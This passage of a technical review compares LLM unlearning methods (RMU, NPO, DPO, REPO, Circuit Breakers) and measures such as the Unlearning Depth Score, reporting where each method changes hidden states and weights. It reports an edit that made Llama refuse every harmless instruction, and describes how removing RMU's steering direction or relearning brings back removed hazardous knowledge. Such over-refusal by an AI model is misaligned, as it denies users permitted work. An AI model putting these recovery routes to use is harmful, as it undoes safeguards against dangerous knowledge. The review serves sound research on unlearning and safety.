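| RMU | 28.8 | 28.8 | 56.8 |
| Adaptive RMU | 23.7 | 26.5 | 55.0 |

The extra forgetting lowered biology accuracy to the level of guessing, but it also lowered MMLU by 1.8 points. Ordinary RMU has a similar trade-off, since raising c improves forgetting but lowers MMLU. Adaptive RMU needs less tuning because one β can work for many layers, but the experimenter still has to find a good β by trial and error.

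Dang and colleagues also added a fixed disturbance to the hidden states of unedited models and found that its relative effect was smaller in later layers. This is another reason to use a larger c in those layers, and it resembles the fall in drift in the four-layer example.

### Is a middle layer better?

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, compared loss positions in another way. They define a G-effect, the dot product of two gradients:

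e = ∇R · ∇L

L is the unlearning loss and R is the model's ordinary prediction loss on some set of texts. A small training step of size η changes R by about −ηe, where e is the G-effect. For example, if e is −5 and the step size is 0.01, the prediction loss rises by about 0.05. Good unlearning therefore needs a strongly negative G-effect on the forget set and a G-effect of zero or more on everything else.

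They calculated this for Llama-2-7B as it unlearned 5% of the TOFU authors, with the RMU loss at positions 11, 22 and 33. The model has 32 layers, so the count probably includes the input embedding. The middle position seemed best. The results also depended heavily on c, and a bad value could work against unlearning. The damage to other data was about as large as the effect on the forget set.

All three positions that Wang and colleagues tested lie outside layers 3 to 10, where Dang and colleagues found RMU effective, so their results do not necessarily contradict the finding that RMU works best in early layers. The studies also differ in model, data and choice of c, and one measured accuracy after training while the other measured gradients during it. Moving the loss from position 11 to position 33 also changes how many layers the gradient can reach, unless the experimenter freezes the rest.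 There is good evidence that the layer matters, but none that the same layer is best across models.

Wang and colleagues also ran full unlearning experiments, with the RMU loss at layer 21 and an added KL term. They measured extraction strength, which reflects how much of a text the model has memorised. On the 5% task, RMU lowered it from 0.77 to 0 on the forget set, but also from 0.83 to 0.13 on other data. NPO lowered the two scores to 0.08 and 0.17. Neither method was selective here, although RMU had lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score by little more than a point. The choice of test probably explains much of this difference. TOFU's other data include more invented authors in the same question format, whereas most of MMLU has little to do with the dangerous topics in WMDP. Similarly, CounterFact's neighbour prompts revealed damage that did not show up on the unrelated facts in zsRE.

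For gradient ascent and NPO, the G-effect was larger in early layers than in middle or late ones. But Hong and colleagues found that restoring late MLP coefficients undid most of the change from output-level unlearning. Both results can be true, because an update to an early layer also changes the input to every later layer.

### A disturbance along one direction

Since RMU pushes all forget states towards one vector, much of its effect might come from simply adding that vector. Informal experiments in 2024 on a public RMU version of Zephyr-7B support this. On dangerous prompts, the hidden states suddenly became longer and turned away from those of the original model just after the layer where the loss is applied. Most of the difference lay along a single direction for each subject area. Removing the difference along these directions made the model write coherent text again and restored a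 good part of its WMDP accuracy.

Removing the disturbance did not recover all of the knowledge, so some of it remained inaccessible for another reason. Training may have reused neurons that had helped with these topics. RMU's original code changes only the value vectors of the trained MLPs. A neuron that is active on dangerous text may now add part of the disturbance instead of its former contribution, which removing the disturbance would not restore. An attempt to check this was inconclusive.

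On this account, RMU changes the weights in different places from the output-level methods. It rewrites value vectors in three layers, which changes the coefficients of all later layers, whereas DPO left value vectors almost unchanged and mainly altered coefficients.

Later work also suggests that much of RMU's effect is reversible. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that standard RMU mostly changes hidden states along the main directions in which they already vary, and that such changes are easy to undo.

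### RMU and NPO on unrelated prompts

Chen and colleagues used RMU and NPO to unlearn WMDP in four models, then examined the models' answers to unrelated questions. For Yi-34B, they used ROUGE-1, which scores word overlap from 0 to 1, to compare answers to 3,000 MMLU prompts before and after unlearning. The overlap was 0.2493 for RMU and 0.0160 for NPO. On 3,000 WMDP prompts, it was 0.1597 for RMU and 0.0187 for NPO.

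The NPO model's answers thus shared almost no words with the originals, whatever the topic. In one example, it answered an ordinary MMLU question with a string of placeholder tokens. But RMU's score of 0.2493 is hard to interpret without knowing how much two answers from the original model would overlap. On BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning, the RMU model scored slightly higher on WMDP (0.785) than on MMLU (0.770), although RMU was meant to change its answers on WMDP.

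Yi-34B is also an extreme case, because NPO had badly damaged it. In the table, the first two numbers in each cell are accuracy on WMDP biology and on MMLU. For the unlearned models, the third number is the accuracy of a classifier that Chen and colleagues trained to tell the unlearned model's written answers from the original's. The classifier was tested on MMLU prompts and would score 50% by guessing.

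| Model | Original | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 64.7 / 58.5 | 30.6 / 57.5 / 53.7 | 24.8 / 48.0 / 99.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.8 / 63.4 | 38.8 / 59.6 / 78.9 | 26.9 / 54.6 / 99.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.5 / 77.6 | 29.7 / 76.2 / 76.9 | 39.4 / 72.1 / 99.7 |
| Yi-34B | 74.0 / 72.4 | 30.8 / 70.6 / 95.8 | 32.9 / 41.5 / 98.9 |

On Zephyr and Llama, NPO removed more biology knowledge than RMU, which might explain some of its extra damage. On Qwen and Yi, RMU removed more and still preserved more of the MMLU score, so these two models provide the best evidence here that RMU's effects are more local. However, each method ran with only one configuration per model, and better settings for NPO might narrow the gap, especially on Yi-34B.

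RMU still changes the model's hidden states on unrelated prompts, though the change barely shows in its written answers. When classifiers were used to distinguish Zephyr with RMU from the original, one given only the text did little better than guessing, but one given the final hidden states was right 98.6% of the time on MMLU.

To find where the traces lie, Chen and colleagues projected the models' internal values on MMLU prompts onto their main directions of variation. For NPO, the unlearned and original models separated clearly in the final normalised hidden state. For RMU, they did not separate there, but they did in the MLPs of the trained layers:

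- layer 7 in Zephyr-7B, where the shift was slight, and in Llama-3.1-8B, where it was clearer;
- layer 10 in Qwen2.5-14B;
- layers 13 to 15 in Yi-34B, most strongly in the first two.

A nonlinear projection also separated the final states of the RMU models from those of the original models. It used the labels "original" and "unlearned" to arrange the points, so some of the separation came from the method itself. The classifier is better evidence because Chen and colleagues tested it on new prompts.

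RMU's trace therefore starts in a few early layers and reaches the output in a form that can't be seen along any single main direction. NPO's trace is easy to see at the output, but that doesn't mean it starts in the last layer. Chen and colleagues looked for RMU's trace in the layers they had trained, and for NPO's in the final state.

### Side behaviours from the choice of direction

*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for disturbing hidden states without regard to the features they encode. If the steering direction can be almost anything, an experimenter could choose one that already represents something in the model. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such a choice in *Beyond forgetting*.

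They trained a linear probe to distinguish two kinds of prompt, such as harmful and harmless instructions, and used the probe's normalised weights as a concept direction v. One version of their method moves forget states to h_ref + c·v, which adds the concept. The other moves them to h_ref − c(h_ref·v)v, which removes some or all of it, depending on c. Both targets modify the original state, whereas RMU's target doesn't include it. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a similar variant that adds random noise to the original state.

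Adding a concept lowered WMDP accuracy about as much as adding a random direction, but it also changed behaviour on other tasks. The table gives percentages for the version that adds a direction.

| Model and task | Original | Random direction | Concept direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct: refuses harmless instructions | 3.8 | 4.8 | 100.0 (refusal) |
| Zephyr-7B: picks the true answer on TruthfulQA | 39.0 | 38.4 | 44.9 (truth) |
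| Zephyr-7B: gives a country's capital with no instruction | 24.6 | 11.2 | 69.0 (capitals) |
| Zephyr-7B: recognises negative sentiment | 82.5 | 77.1 | 43.9 (positive) |
| Mistral-7B: recognises positive sentiment | 89.8 | 6.1 | 36.0 (negative) |

The most striking result for behavioural locality is that Llama refused every harmless instruction in the test, even though its MMLU score fell only from 63.8% to 62.5%. Someone who checked only WMDP and MMLU would have judged the edit successful and selective.

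These side effects appear on prompts in neither the forget set nor the retain set. The retain set was Wikipedia text, which contains few instructions or quiz questions, so the retain term did little to keep the added direction out of the hidden states on such prompts.

Random directions weren't always harmless either. In the last row of the table, the random direction did more damage than the concept direction, and 93.2% of Mistral's answers were neither "positive" nor "negative". The concept directions also affected unrelated tasks. For example, the capitals direction lowered Zephyr's score on antonyms from 6.1% to 0. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues' own figures therefore don't support their description of unrelated tasks as unaffected.

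The direction has to stay fixed during training. In an experiment that drew a new random direction at every step, WMDP accuracy stayed at 53.1%, compared with 26.5% for a fixed direction and 54.4% for the original model. When a squared loss has many targets, the best single output is their average. Uniformly random directions average to zero, so the average target is h_ref, the original hidden state. Consistent with this, the trained hidden states had a cosine similarity to the originals of 0.98 with resampling and 0.11 with a fixed direction.

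### Interventions that change no weights

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues also added concept directions while the model was running, without any training. This changed how truthfully the model answered, but WMDP and MMLU scores either stayed the same or fell together, so the method did not unlearn selectively. Other methods intervene on the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) sets chosen features to fixed values under certain conditions. It presents this as an alternative to RMU, whose weight changes are hard to interpret and take a lot of compute to train. But suppressing a feature does not necessarily remove the knowledge associated with it. In *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (ICML 2026),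 suppressing a single French-specific feature in Google's Gemma 3 stopped the model from producing French. The model still understood French and its MMLU score remained intact, so a test that only asked it to write in French would have wrongly suggested that it had lost the language.

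## Output and representation losses on the same models: the REPO study

So far, DPO, NPO and RMU have mostly appeared in separate studies, with different models, data and measures of change. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues ran all three on the same models, along with their own method, REPO, and an earlier one, Circuit Breakers. They trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium and base Gemma 2B to avoid toxic text, using the pairs of continuations from the DPO study by Lee, Bai and colleagues.

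The REPO study concludes that losses on hidden states change later layers than those changed by losses on outputs, and that REPO's changes are also concentrated on toxic words. The claim about words is better supported than the claim about layers, because in methods like RMU the experimenter chooses which layer the loss is applied to.

### Making toxic and clean text look alike

REPO stands for Representation Erasure-based Preference Optimization. Each training example is a prompt with a clean continuation and a toxic one, as in DPO, but REPO tries to make the hidden states of the two continuations indistinguishable:

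1. The model reads the prompt with each continuation, and REPO takes the last layer's hidden state at every token.
2. A small classifier, called the discriminator, looks at one hidden state at a time and estimates the probability q that it came from the toxic version. Its loss is −log q for a toxic token and −log(1 − q) for a clean one, and training lowers this loss.
3. The gradient of the same loss then passes back into the language model with its sign flipped, a technique called gradient reversal. The model's weights therefore move in the direction that makes the discriminator worse.
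4. A KL term holds the model's next-token probabilities on the clean version close to those of the reference model, token by token.

The language model's objective is

L = α L_KL − (1 − α) L_disc

If the discriminator assigns 90% probability to the correct label at every token, L_disc is about 0.105. If it can only guess, q is 0.5 and L_disc is about 0.693. The language model is trained to raise L_disc from the first value towards the second. Giving every token the same hidden state would achieve this, but the KL term would penalise it heavily because the model could no longer predict clean text.

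The paper set α to 0.2 for both GPT-2 models and 0.5 for Gemma. The appendix describes α as the weight on the discriminator term, but the formula gives that term a weight of 1 − α, so it isn't clear whether its weight in GPT-2 was 0.2 or 0.8.

Working on hidden states makes sense because the logits depend only on the final one. If a toxic continuation led to the same final state as a clean one, the model would predict the same next word after both. Training against the discriminator requires less than this. The discriminator receives each state without its prompt or its clean counterpart, so the toxic and clean states only need to be similar as collections. Pairing the continuations helps by keeping topic and length similar in both collections, which leaves toxicity as the main difference.

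REPO also does not directly train the model to avoid a toxic first word in a continuation. The model predicts that word from the hidden state at the last prompt token, which is the same whether the continuation is toxic or not because tokens cannot attend to later ones. The discriminator therefore cannot distinguish the two cases at that position, and the KL term penalizes changes to the model's original prediction. If REPO makes a toxic first word less likely, the effect has to carry over from training at later positions.

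### Circuit Breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, designed their method to interrupt chat models when they begin a harmful answer. On harmful text, the loss at a chosen layer is

max(0, cos(h, h_ref))

where h is the hidden state in the model being trained and h_ref is the original one. RMU pulls every such state towards one random vector, but Circuit Breakers accept any state at right angles to the original or further away. If the original state is (3, 0), then (0, 1), (0, −20) and (−2, 5) all give a loss of zero. A second term keeps the hidden states of harmless text near their original values. Training starts with all the weight on the harmful text and ends with an even split.

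On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method reduced compliance with plain harmful requests from 12.4% to 1.2%, while MMLU fell only from 65.6% to 65.0%. But refusals of ordinary requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2%, another side effect that an average benchmark score would not show.

Since drift is one minus the cosine similarity, the Circuit Breakers loss reaches zero exactly when drift reaches 1. A drift heatmap for this method therefore partly shows what the method was trained to produce. Zou and colleagues also apply the loss to every token of the harmful exchange, including the user's words, so the drift should spread across tokens.

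### Toxicity scores and general ability

The table gives toxicity scores before and after training. The scores are an automated classifier's estimates of how likely the text is to be toxic. "Paired" prompts come from the same dataset as the training pairs, and "provoking" prompts are the 1,199 from the earlier DPO studies. The last column gives MMLU accuracy in per cent.

| Method | GPT-2 Medium, paired | GPT-2 Medium, provoking | Gemma, paired | Gemma, provoking | Gemma, MMLU |
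|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.281 | 0.513 | 0.208 | 0.486 | 41.8 |
| REPO | 0.116 | 0.206 | 0.083 | 0.215 | 42.2 |
| DPO | 0.144 | 0.224 | 0.146 | 0.244 | 42.2 |
| NPO | 0.143 | 0.230 | 0.247 | 0.439 | 42.3 |
| RMU | 0.215 | 0.363 | 0.206 | 0.356 | 41.1 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.120 | 0.332 | 0.160 | 0.412 | 41.8 |

REPO has the lowest toxicity in every column, but on the provoking prompts DPO comes within 0.02 of it on GPT-2 and 0.03 on Gemma. Circuit Breakers nearly matches REPO on GPT-2's paired prompts but does much worse on the provoking ones. Representation-level methods do poorly as a group, since DPO beats both RMU and Circuit Breakers on provoking prompts in both models.

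No MMLU score changed by more than a point, so the benchmark hardly distinguishes the methods. The small change is unsurprising for NPO, which barely reduced Gemma's toxicity on the provoking prompts and increased it on the paired ones.

A comparison on GPT-2 Small is more informative about side effects. One baseline trained the model only on the clean continuations, with the ordinary prediction loss. Another adapted SURE, an erasure method that some of the same researchers had developed earlier for image classifiers. A simpler version of REPO replaced the usual two-layer discriminator with a linear one.

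| Training on GPT-2 Small | Toxicity, provoking prompts | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.512 | 28.0 |
| Clean continuations only | 0.445 | 45.8 |
| SURE-style erasure | 0.375 | 34.0 |
| REPO, linear discriminator | 0.240 | 28.3 |
| REPO | 0.191 | 28.2 |

(The accompanying text gives 34 as the perplexity for training on clean continuations alone, but in the table that figure belongs to SURE.)

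Training on harmless text alone did more damage than REPO, probably because of how the researchers produced that text. They generated the clean continuations by taking GPT-2's most probable token at each step. If that token had a probability of 0.4, the ordinary loss pushes it towards 1, and the model becomes overconfident on real text. REPO's KL term instead trains the model to keep the token at 0.4 and all the alternatives at their original probabilities. A good part of REPO's behavioural locality may come from this term, which is an output-level loss.

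REPO ended with the lowest toxicity of the five methods in all twelve tests of whether toxic behaviour could be restored, although in one of them its toxicity score on GPT-2 Medium still rose from 0.206 to 0.308.

### REPO's larger weight changes

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues measured weight distance in each layer for REPO, DPO and NPO. The distance increases towards the late layers for all three methods, but it is much larger for REPO, especially from the middle of the network onwards. They attribute REPO's larger distances to its loss acting directly on the final layer's hidden states, whereas the DPO and NPO losses act on output probabilities.

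The positions differ very little, however, since only the final normalisation and the output matrix lie between the last hidden state and the logits.

The losses differ much more in what they require. DPO can succeed by shifting the relative probabilities of two responses. REPO has to remove anything in a toxic token's hidden state that the discriminator can use to identify it as toxic, and the discriminator keeps learning new ways to do this. REPO could well require larger changes to the weights as a result.

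The learning rates also differed:

| Model | REPO | DPO | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.000002 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.000005 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.00005 | 0.00001 | 0.000005 |

The researchers trained REPO with steps two to ten times as large as those for DPO and NPO, whose gradients they also capped. These training settings may explain some of the gap in weight distance. They may also explain some of the gap in durability, since durability depended heavily on the learning rate in Xu and colleagues' experiments. A comparison at equal learning rates, or at equal weight distance, would show how much of REPO's advantage comes from its loss.

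REPO's larger edits did little harm to performance on ordinary text (perplexity 28.2). Weight distance therefore predicts side effects poorly here, as it did in the worked example of ROME's update.

### Drift at the toxic words

The heatmaps compare hidden states on a single toxic continuation in GPT-2 Small. REPO changes the hidden states strongly in the late layers and almost only at the toxic tokens, while neighboring tokens barely change. DPO and NPO cause weaker changes across many tokens and layers. Circuit Breakers and RMU also act mainly in late layers, but Circuit Breakers change whole layers regardless of the word, and RMU's changes are scattered.

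RMU and Circuit Breakers were unlikely to single out the toxic words because their losses treat every token of the unwanted text alike, including neutral words. REPO also labels all of these tokens as toxic, but its discriminator can only learn to recognise the ones whose hidden states differ from those in clean text.

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues tested whether this token-by-token comparison produces the locality by dividing the text into segments, averaging the hidden states within each, and giving the discriminator only the averages. The drift on the same toxic sentence then spread over many tokens. They report that the balance between toxicity and utility also got worse, but they give no figures.

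A small calculation with a linear discriminator shows why averaging has this effect. The push on a hidden state is the error q − d times a fixed direction, where d is 1 for toxic text and 0 for clean text. Suppose one word in a four-word toxic continuation is an insult.

- Token by token, the three neutral words look the same as they do in clean text, so q is 0.5. Their pushes are −0.5 in toxic text and +0.5 in clean text, and these cancel over the training set. The insult occurs only in toxic text, so nothing cancels its push. If q is 0.8, the error is −0.2, or −0.05 after averaging the loss over four tokens.
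- With one four-word segment, suppose the discriminator again gives q = 0.8. The error is −0.2 for the segment as a whole. Each hidden state makes up a quarter of the average, so each of the four words gets a push of −0.05.

The insult receives the same push in both versions, but the segment version also gives that push to the neutral words. REPO's actual discriminator has two layers, so the direction of the push can vary from state to state. Averaging still gives every token in a segment the same push.

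This experiment is the study's strongest evidence about what determines where an edit takes effect, because it changes one feature of the method and keeps the rest. But it covers only one sentence, and it concerns token positions rather than layers. The heatmap also does not show how REPO prevents toxic words in the first place, because the model predicts an insult from the hidden state one token earlier, and the state at the insult determines what the model predicts next.

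### A U-shape across neurons

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues also looked at individual MLP neurons, using a linear probe to find a toxic direction w, as in the earlier DPO studies. They compared the 2,000 neurons whose value vectors point most strongly along w, the 2,000 that point most strongly against it, and 2,000 random others. For each neuron, they measured the absolute change in its coefficient, averaged over all the toxic examples.

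REPO, DPO and NPO all changed coefficients in a U-shaped pattern, with the largest changes in neurons aligned with or against the toxic direction and the smallest in neurons nearly perpendicular to it. The most toxic neurons changed considerably more under REPO than under DPO or NPO. On a single prompt, REPO's largest changes were again at the toxic tokens.

Almost any loss that moves hidden states along w should produce this shape, so the height of the curve is more informative about REPO than its shape. A neuron adds cv to the residual stream, so raising its coefficient c slightly moves the state along w in proportion to v·w. Ignoring effects that pass through later layers, neurons with a large positive or negative v·w therefore have the most influence, and a neuron whose v is at right angles to w has none.

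The U-shape fits Yang and colleagues' finding that neurons pointing against the toxic direction also contribute to DPO's effect. But the curve shows only absolute changes, so it doesn't distinguish a coefficient that rose and made the text more toxic from one that fell and made it less toxic. The measurements also don't establish how much of REPO's effect depends on the most toxic neurons, which would take a patching test like the one Yang and colleagues ran on DPO.

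All three methods barely changed the direction of the value vectors. For the 2,000 most toxic neurons, the vectors' cosine similarity to the originals stayed very close to 1, though it dropped slightly more under REPO. This is compatible with REPO's larger weight distance because cosine similarity is insensitive to small changes. A vector can move by 14% of its length, perpendicular to its original direction, and still have a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the original.

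### Do representation losses act late?

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues argue that late changes are "a feature of targeting internal representations directly", since REPO, RMU and Circuit Breakers all show them. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version, *REPO*, describes REPO's edits as deep (meaning late) and localised.

REPO's late drift has a simpler explanation. Its discriminator takes the last layer's hidden states as input, so training succeeds only if those states change. The researchers note that the discriminator could be attached to any layer, but they used the last one in all their experiments. If they had attached it to an early layer, its loss would not have changed the weights of later layers.

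RMU and Circuit Breakers apply their losses at layers chosen by the researcher. The study's hyperparameter tables give the learning rates, the loss weights and RMU's steering coefficient, but not these layers, so we can't tell whether the late drift in the heatmaps comes from the methods themselves or from where the loss was applied. The study can't have used the original Circuit Breakers layers, 10 and 20, because GPT-2 Small has only 12 layers. Even layer 7, the usual choice for RMU in a 32-layer model, would be past the middle of GPT-2 Small.

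Other settings also cast doubt on whether these RMU results are typical of representation losses. The steering coefficient was 500 for all three models, although a good value depends on the length of the hidden states. With a weight of 0.95 between forgetting and retaining, the retain term was at most 19 times as heavy as the forget term, whereas the ratios for the larger models in the previous section were 350 to 1,300. On toxic prompts, the resulting models produced largely unintelligible text. If the researchers placed the loss in the last layer to match REPO, that may also have hurt, since Wang and colleagues found that RMU became unstable at the last of the three positions they tried.

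Studies that do report the layer show the change starting or peaking near the loss:

| Method and model | Number of layers | Site of the forgetting loss | Where hidden states changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPO, GPT-2 Small | 12 | Layer 12 | Late layers, at toxic tokens |
| RMU, Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | Layer 7 | A clear trace in the MLP at layer 7 |
| Circuit Breakers, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32 | Layers 10 and 20 | From layer 10, with little change at layer 5 |
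| RMU, Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | Layer 20 | A marked drop in similarity at layer 20 |
| NPO, Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | Output | Mainly from layer 24 |

For Circuit Breakers, Zou and colleagues trained small add-on matrices in every layer up to 20, so the loss at layer 10 could have changed the hidden states at layer 5, but it had little effect there. The hidden states began to drift about a third of the way through the network, close to the layer where the loss was applied.

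The two Llama-3.2-3B rows come from *PrivUn*, in which Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove private details such as email addresses. They measured similarity with CKA, as in the study of code models. Under NPO, similarity stayed above 0.98 until it fell sharply at layer 24. Under RMU, it dropped to 0.83 at layer 20. In this model the output loss acted at a later layer than the representation loss, the opposite of the general rule that Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues propose.

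Part of the disagreement may come from the measures. CKA subtracts the average hidden state before comparing, so it cannot detect a shift that is the same for every input. Lee, Bai and colleagues found that DPO produced roughly this kind of shift in GPT-2. An output-level method could therefore cause weak drift across many layers, as in the REPO heatmaps, while CKA shows almost no change until the last few layers.

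Late divergence also occurs with losses that are not applied to hidden states. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares models before and after unlearning in five languages. The hidden states remained very similar for the first two-thirds of the layers, apart from a somewhat larger early change for Chinese, then diverged sharply. The paper interprets this as a change near the output that leaves the earlier encoding of the knowledge largely intact.

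RMU's larger change in Llama-3.2-3B made the model much worse at answering questions about ordinary news. Its score fell from 27.4 to 8.4, compared with a fall to 23.8 under NPO. MMLU fell by only about two points. However, RMU removed the private details more thoroughly. After further training, the model gave 18% of them, compared with 57% for NPO and 13% for a model that had never learned them.

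Chen, Wang and colleagues then varied the starting layer of their alternative to RMU. From that layer up to the output, the method moves hidden states towards those of the model before it learned the private data. When they started at layer 16, the hidden states changed at first but returned towards those of the unedited model in later layers, even though the loss covered those layers too. Starting at layer 20 produced a lasting change. Further training then brought back 34% of the private details, compared with 48% when starting at layer 16 and 49% at layer 24. With the start at layer 20, the score on news questions stayed at 27.7, avoiding most of the damage that RMU had done from the same layer.

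## Measuring how much knowledge remains in each layer: the Unlearning Depth Score

Drift and weight distance show that a method changed a layer, but a hidden state can change a lot and still contain the forgotten answer. In May 2026, Lee and colleagues proposed the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS), which tests how much of the answer a model can still recover from each layer. It uses three models. The full model learned both the forget set and the retain set, the retain model learned only the retain set, and the unlearned model is the full model after an attempt to remove the forget set.

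### Two rounds of patching

Each test item pairs a question about one of TOFU's invented authors with the correct answer. Lee and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to split each answer into an opening phrase, such as "Ji-Yeon Park was born in", and the fact, "Seoul, South Korea". The score uses only the fact's tokens. Every model receives the correct text up to each of these tokens, so the score can be computed even for an unlearned model that would refuse to answer.

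The patches go in at the positions where the model predicts the tokens of the fact.

1. In Stage 1, the experimenter replaces the full model's hidden states at layer l with the retain model's and records how far the log-probability of the fact falls, averaged over its tokens. Call this drop Aₗ. A large drop means that the full model's states held something about the fact that the retain model's states lack. The score uses only layers where Aₗ is above 0.05.
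2. In Stage 2, the unlearned model supplies the states instead, which gives a second drop, Bₗ. If unlearning erased the fact at this layer, Bₗ should be about as large as Aₗ. If the fact is intact, the full model can still use it and Bₗ is close to zero.

The layer erasure ratio is Bₗ/Aₗ, cut off at 0 and 1. The score for one question is the average of these ratios, weighted by the Stage 1 drops:

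UDS = Σ Aₗ · ratioₗ / Σ Aₗ

As before, 0 means intact knowledge and 1 means erasure to the retain model's level. Here is an example with four layers:

| Layer | Stage 1 drop | Stage 2 drop | Erasure ratio | Weight × ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.01 | Excluded | – |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.75 | 3.0 |

The score is 3.5/6.5, or about 0.54. This is higher than the plain average of the three ratios, 0.33, because the last layer has the largest weight and supplies most of the total.

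Late layers can also dominate the score in a real model. For the "historical fiction" question, the Stage 1 drop rose from 0.053 at layer 7 to 1.713 at layer 15, the last of the model's 16 layers (numbered from 0). The logits are computed directly from that layer's state, so its ratio mostly reflects what the unlearned model would have predicted anyway. UDS therefore includes a good deal of output-level evidence, even though it measures internal states.

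The threshold of 0.05 keeps very small drops out of the denominator. On average, 10.9 of the 16 layers pass it. Six of the 400 questions have no layer that passes, and the score leaves them out.

### Testing the score on known cases

TOFU includes models that never saw some of the authors, so Lee and colleagues could check the score against a known amount of missing knowledge:

| Share of the forget set the model never saw | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
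|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| 10% | 0.153 | 0.151 | 0.101 |
| 50% | 0.496 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The score in the last row has to be 1, because the same model supplies the states in both stages. The two middle rows are the real test, and their scores are close to the unseen share. But a model that never saw half of the authors presumably knows some facts fully and others not at all. Getting the right average over such facts is easier than measuring how much remains of a single fact that unlearning has partly removed.

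The larger comparison tested UDS and 19 other measures on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. To test faithfulness, Lee and colleagues took 30 models trained with the forget set and 30 trained without it. They then calculated how often each measure put a randomly chosen pair, one from each group, in the right order, where guessing would score 0.5.

Lee and colleagues tested robustness separately on 150 unlearned models from eight methods. They compressed each model's weights to four bits (quantization), or trained it for one epoch on the forget set (relearning), and measured it again. The score should stay the same after quantization. After relearning, the measured knowledge should rise by as much as it does in the retain model, which is learning the material for the first time. If it rises by 0.1 in the retain model and 0.3 in the unlearned one, the stability score is 1 − 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. A larger rise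 than the retain model's suggests that the measure had missed some remaining knowledge.

| Measure | Faithfulness | Stability after quantization | Stability after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDS | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 |
| Truth Ratio | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 |
| Fisher information | 0.712 | 0.583 | 0.946 |
| CKA | 0.648 | 0.997 | 0.013 |

Truth Ratio compares the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers, using only the model's outputs. It separates the two groups better than the logit lens does, but its scores are badly misleading for unlearned models that can quickly relearn.

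With 30 models in each group, there are 900 pairs. UDS gets about 26 wrong, the logit lens about 66 and CKA about 317. UDS's lead over the logit lens is fairly small for a test with 60 models, but its lead over CKA is hard to explain by chance. The stability figures are less directly comparable because each measure was tested only on models that it classified as unlearned and that kept at least 80% of their general ability.

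### What CKA, Fisher information and the logit lens measure

CKA compares how two models arrange the same set of texts. For each model, one takes the hidden states at a given layer and makes a table of the dot products between every pair of texts, then centres the table to remove the effect of the average state. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables, K and L:

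CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √( Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ² )

The result is 1 if both models place the texts in the same pattern, up to a change of scale. *POUR* (2025), which proposes an unlearning method, defends CKA because it stays the same when all the states are rotated or multiplied by a constant. This makes CKA very different from drift. If every hidden state turned by 90 degrees in the same plane, drift would be 1, but CKA would also be 1, which for CKA means no change.

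CKA can mislead because it gives most weight to whatever varies most between texts, which may not be the forgotten fact. Suppose four texts have the hidden states (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1), where the first number encodes style and the second encodes the answer.

| Change to the hidden states | CKA with the original | Is the answer still there? |
|---|---|---|
| Set the second number to 0 | Above 0.999 | No |
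| Shrink the first number from ±10 to ±1 | 0.71 | Yes |

Completely erasing the answer barely changes CKA, while a harmless change in style lowers it a lot. In a related result, *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) reports that CKA failed a test of sensitivity to principal components, the main directions in which hidden states vary.

Lee and colleagues turn CKA into an erasure score by asking how much closer the unlearned model has moved to the retain model:

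erasure = (CKA(unlearned, retain) − CKA(full, retain)) / (1 − CKA(full, retain))

The full and retain models share 90% of their TOFU data, so they may be very similar. If the CKA between them were 0.98, an unlearned model with a CKA of 0.99 to the retain model would count as half erased, and one with 0.97 as not erased. Small changes unrelated to the forget set could easily determine the result.

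CKA can still show which layers changed, and the studies of code models and private data used it for that. But a drop in CKA in the late layers is not evidence that those layers lost the knowledge.

For Fisher information, Lee and colleagues selected the 0.1% of weights in each layer whose sensitivity to the forget set was most clearly higher in the retain model than in the full model. They then checked whether unlearning had raised the sensitivity of those weights to the retain model's level. Selecting 0.01% or 1% instead made little difference. They argue that Fisher information performed poorly because gradients reflect the course of training more than what a model knows. It was also the least stable of the 20 measures under quantization, which distorts the gradients.

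The logit lens does much better because it tests for the answer itself. *Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) provides independent support from models that certainly still contain the facts. Kaleem taught GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base the birthplaces of fictional people, then made the models unlearn some of these facts while keeping the lower layers frozen, so everything those layers had encoded was still there. The models' answers barely distinguished them from a model that had never learned the facts, scoring 0.51 to 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The highest logit lens reading in the middle layers scored 0.88 to 1.00.

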